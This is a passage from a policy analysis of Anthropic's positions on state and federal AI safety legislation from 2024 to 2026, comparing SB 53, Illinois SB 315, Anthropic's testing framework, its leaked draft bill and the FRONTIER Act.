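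California adopted a similar approach in SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk before deploying a powerful new model, and report critical incidents within fifteen days, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024. Developers that break the commitments in their own frameworks face fines. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025 and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" SB 1047. This was a harsher judgment of SB 1047 than Amodei's August letter or the October post had given. On testing, Anthropic wanted SB 53 to go further and require developers to give more detail about their evaluations.

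New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the duties in all three states as nearly identical, except that only Illinois requires an audit. The table compares the three states' laws with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

| Bill | Testing before release | Yearly outside audit | Ban on release at unreasonable risk |
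|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Required, by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, California | Developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment | No | No |
| RAISE, New York | Much the same as SB 53 | No | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | Much the same as SB 53 | Yes | No |

The disclosure laws create some pressure to test, since a developer can hardly summarize a risk assessment it has not made. But they let the developer choose the tests, and a bad result does not prevent a release.

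In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as models improved or competition grew. The law does much more to ensure that companies publish a framework than to keep them from weakening its contents. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to stop development, but it did so openly, which is most of what a disclosure law requires.

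The Illinois law comes closest to answering Amodei's complaint of November 2024. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor can find that a company has not done what it said it would, but the law does not require the auditor to test the model. Legislators delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028, two years after SB 1047's audits would have begun.

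A federal bill came closer to what Amodei had asked for at a 2023 Senate hearing. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators who had led that hearing, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers to submit to federal evaluation. Amodei's later list of legislation Anthropic supported includes the three state laws and a federal transparency standard, but not this bill. The list is short and covers only what the company supported, so the omission is weak evidence of how Anthropic regarded the bill.

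### Two readings of the record

Amodei defended Anthropic's choice in June 2026, when he called for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous, but nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a law written then would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the most serious risks, and that disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law later.

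He supports this with Anthropic's experience of its own policy. If a company sets its safety requirements in advance, he writes, the least important ones can take up 95% of the compliance effort, and the list can miss some of the biggest risks. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a statute than in a company's policy.

The essay also gives a political explanation, separate from its argument that an early testing law would be bad policy. Amodei writes that measures such as transparency laws "felt like all that was possible" because most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary technology and would not accept more. This explanation fits Washington in 2025, when Congress was considering whether to forbid state AI laws altogether. It fits California in 2024 less well, because both houses of the legislature passed a bill with mandatory testing, and Anthropic gave it lukewarm support.

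A critic could say that Amodei insisted testing absolutely had to be mandatory, and that his company then spent a year and a half backing laws that did not mandate it. The critic could add that those laws required little change from Anthropic, which acknowledged in its endorsement of SB 53 that the bill would formalize practices that it and many of its competitors already followed. Discussing an earlier Amodei essay on AI risk, Lawfare recommended some skepticism toward his policy views because he has "significant skin in the game".

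The documents don't support the harsher version of this criticism, that the company favored compulsory testing only when no bill was at stake. From June 2023 onward Anthropic kept saying that governments should develop good tests before requiring them, and Amodei repeated that caution in San Francisco. The institutes' test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown that good tests were hard to develop. If the October post is a good guide to what Amodei meant, SB 53 also achieved a fair part of what he called for, because a Californian developer that ignores its own published framework now risks a fine.

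Amodei's deadline is harder to reconcile with what followed. It fell in May 2026, eighteen months after the San Francisco meeting, and nothing in Anthropic's 2025 proposals would have produced mandatory testing by then. The White House submission made such testing conditional on future evidence, and the July framework left out even the outside verification that the company had asked for the previous October. Caution about how to write a testing law is a good reason to start with a narrow one, but a weaker reason to propose none. Anthropic could have proposed a single compulsory test for help with biological weapons, where it was already reporting worrying results. It published its proposal for compulsory testing in June 2026.

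## Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for compulsory testing

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require AI companies to put their most powerful models through independent safety tests, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026). Amodei explained the reasons in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The company's legislative proposal, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, supplies most of the details missing from his San Francisco remark, but it is more tentative than the essay about stopping a release.

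### Why Amodei thought the time had come

Amodei writes in the essay that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" over the previous few months. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cyber abilities convinced him that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He thinks biological risks might follow soon, and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own might come not long after.

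Amodei himself says a good testing law had to wait until the dangers became clearer, and Mythos Preview met that condition for cyberattacks. For the other risks in his proposal, he was still relying mostly on forecasts. In a footnote, he suggests that severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse. That is a good reason not to wait for proof, but it applied equally in 2024.

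President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary review of AI models. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a greater role for government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted it to require testing.

### Which companies and which dangers

Amodei had not specified in San Francisco which models a testing law should cover. The framework proposed in Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that meet two conditions. A developer must build models that take more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, and it must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the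 companies that meet both.

The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, so it is mainly the financial condition that exempts smaller companies. A start-up that trained a dangerous model for $300 million could be exempt until its revenue or spending grew. Newsom had made much the same objection to SB 1047. Anthropic partly addresses this by proposing that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and by saying that a threshold based on what models can do may make sense later.

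The framework covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. It leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 1047 included. Automated research may be the hardest of the four to test for, because it depends on how fast a whole company is progressing as well as on what one model can do. METR and Anthropic later disagreed on this point.

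### Who would do the testing

Amodei's essay calls for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Under the framework, developers would test their own models against all four risks, publish the results when they release a materially more capable model, and publish a risk report at least every six months. Each developer would also have to begin regularly engaging an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

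This addresses Amodei's 2024 complaint that nobody checks whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic also proposes that anyone reading the public version of a company's report should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. Anthropic's own August 2026 report would have had difficulty meeting this demanding standard, given METR's criticism of the public version.

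The framework does not clearly require an independent test before each release. Amodei compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the FAA must certify a new airliner's design before an airline can put it into service. Under the framework, a developer could run its own tests, publish the results and release the model months before the independent review. If Bloomberg's paraphrase of the 2024 remark is accurate, Amodei wanted testing before release, and the framework assigns that testing mainly to the developer.

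The rules would partly cover models that a company uses only internally. Risk reports would have to include any internal model that is substantially riskier than those the company offers to customers, but the framework doesn't make clear whether the government could order a company to stop using one. Six months is also a long gap between reports on a model already in use. Anthropic acknowledges that faster progress may require more frequent reports.

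### What would happen to a model that failed

The largest gap in the 2024 remark was what should happen after a bad test result. In the essay, Amodei writes that the government should be able to block or reverse a release if a model does not meet high safety standards. The framework lists this power under "possible approaches" and suggests that policymakers could start with something lighter.

Anthropic's firm recommendations are narrower. It wants the law to prohibit false statements about compliance, protect whistleblowers, and penalize companies that fail to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. Penalties would rise with a company's global revenue and be higher for repeat offenders, though Anthropic proposes no amounts.

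For the power to block, the framework lists four violations that an agency could act on:

- The company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the model's safeguards in place.

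The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Under the ground concerning time and access, a company that narrowed an evaluator's access, as Apollo Research says OpenAI did, could be barred from releasing its next model.

The last ground provides a rough pass mark, which the government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet lacked. The standard is stated in words, so someone would still have to decide what counts as "significant". A developer is unlikely to declare its own product catastrophically dangerous, so the evaluator would usually have to decide.

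Anthropic suggests several safeguards against political abuse, which legislators could combine. The agency might have to sue for remedies rather than impose them itself, with temporary orders or a fast-tracked case available when a catastrophe was imminent. It might be allowed to act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in expedited court review.

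Under the framework, Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, federal law should displace only state rules on the specific functions it takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits under other state laws.

### Would the rules protect large companies?

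In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, that is, to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Amodei replied that month that SB 53, the California law his company had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Axios expected the June 2026 proposal to bring more such accusations.

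Anthropic's answer in March 2024 was to require only a few tests. The framework's financial threshold is a better answer, because it exempts most start-ups. Anthropic would still have some advantage, since it already publishes risk reports and works with METR, and the new duties would probably burden it less than a large rival that does neither. That might be a reason for Anthropic to like the law, but it hardly shows that the public would be better off without it.

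### Are there enough evaluators?

Anthropic acknowledges in the framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Its proposals include standards and possibly licenses for evaluators, government or pooled industry funding, and a government agency that could eventually do the evaluations itself. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

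These are sensible ideas, but most would take longer than the six months developers would be given to engage an evaluator. Anthropic's arrangement with METR involves six people at one company. If a law took effect before there were enough qualified evaluators, reviews would tend to be shallow, and the public might mistake them for thorough ones.

### Could a government misuse the power to block?

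In June 2026 the Trump administration sent Anthropic an export control directive, and the company took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology abroad and were not designed to test the safety of AI models. Anthropic responded that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation process. The company later continued the Fable line with Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

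The episode supports both sides of the argument. It shows why a company would fear a broad government power to block models. But the government took two models off the market without a testing law, so refusing to pass one does not prevent it from blocking models. A statute with defined grounds for blocking and a right of appeal could protect developers better, provided that it also stopped the government from blocking models by other means.

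### The leaked draft bill

Anthropic's concern about misuse strongly influenced what it did next. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

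In several places the draft was weaker than the framework. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic had warned of this in June. The draft's rigidity is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's insistence in San Francisco that the rules stay flexible.

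To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. Under the framework, an evaluator's finding of significant risk could be enough for the agency to seek a remedy, but the draft would require the department to build a separate case, which gives the evaluation much less effect.

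The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This appears to conflict with the framework's condition that federal law first match its strongest measures. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Cimino also said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling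 legislators what it is asking for.

The draft fits poorly with Sacks's accusation, because a company trying to burden its competitors would be expected to ask for heavy rules, and safety advocates attacked this text for being too light. Hashim thought Anthropic wrote it to protect itself from a hostile executive branch. That motive is understandable after the export control directive, but it led Anthropic to propose a law under which a dangerous model would be difficult to stop.

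### The FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced on 23 July. The bill had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

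The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model before or at release, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check their compliance.

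The strictest duties would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These companies would have to retain an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would report at least every six months on whether their safety measures were adequate, so a company that followed a weak policy could pass the yearly audit but fail this assessment. The bill also explicitly covers internal use, which Anthropic's framework is less clear about.

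To pass, a company would have to protect against a model's catastrophic risk well enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed it. This standard is more definite than asking whether a risk is "significant", but no easier to apply. Evaluators would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, and a very useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

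If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use by emergency order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The table compares this with Anthropic's two proposals.

| Question | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must evaluators have a license? | Suggested as an option | No | Yes |
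| Who could block a model? | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal court | The Commerce Secretary |
| On what risk? | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion | Imminent risk on the same scale |
| Would it override state frontier AI laws? | Only if federal law is at least as strong | Yes | Yes |

Because evaluators are scarce, the FRONTIER Act gives the largest developers a year to comply after the department first licenses an evaluator with enough capacity. This avoids an impossible deadline, but a department that is slow or unwilling to license evaluators could postpone the duty indefinitely.

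The bill gives less protection against misuse than Anthropic wants. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and during that time a company could challenge it in court only by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. A Secretary acting in bad faith could do a lot of damage in that period. But emergency orders would become the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order based on other grounds, as an export control directive might be, could still fall outside that limit.

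The bill would require large developers to assess their own models and use the results in deciding whether to release them. Like the framework, it would not require an outside evaluator to approve each model before release. Anthropic does not appear to have endorsed the bill.

### Federal law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires a company to test an AI model before releasing it. In September, the bill most likely to create such a requirement was one that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were negotiating in the Senate. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said no other bill had a chance before 2027. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

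The senators later came close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, relayed by Newsquawk (2026). Anthropic had asked Congress for compulsory testing in June, but was now reportedly helping to delay the bill most likely to pass. It is unclear from Newsquawk's summary what the disagreements were about, or whether Anthropic wanted a stricter or looser bill.

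In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that testing and other precautions were no longer enough, and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He returned to legislation on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for a law, including testing and auditing, and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The next day, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside the company.
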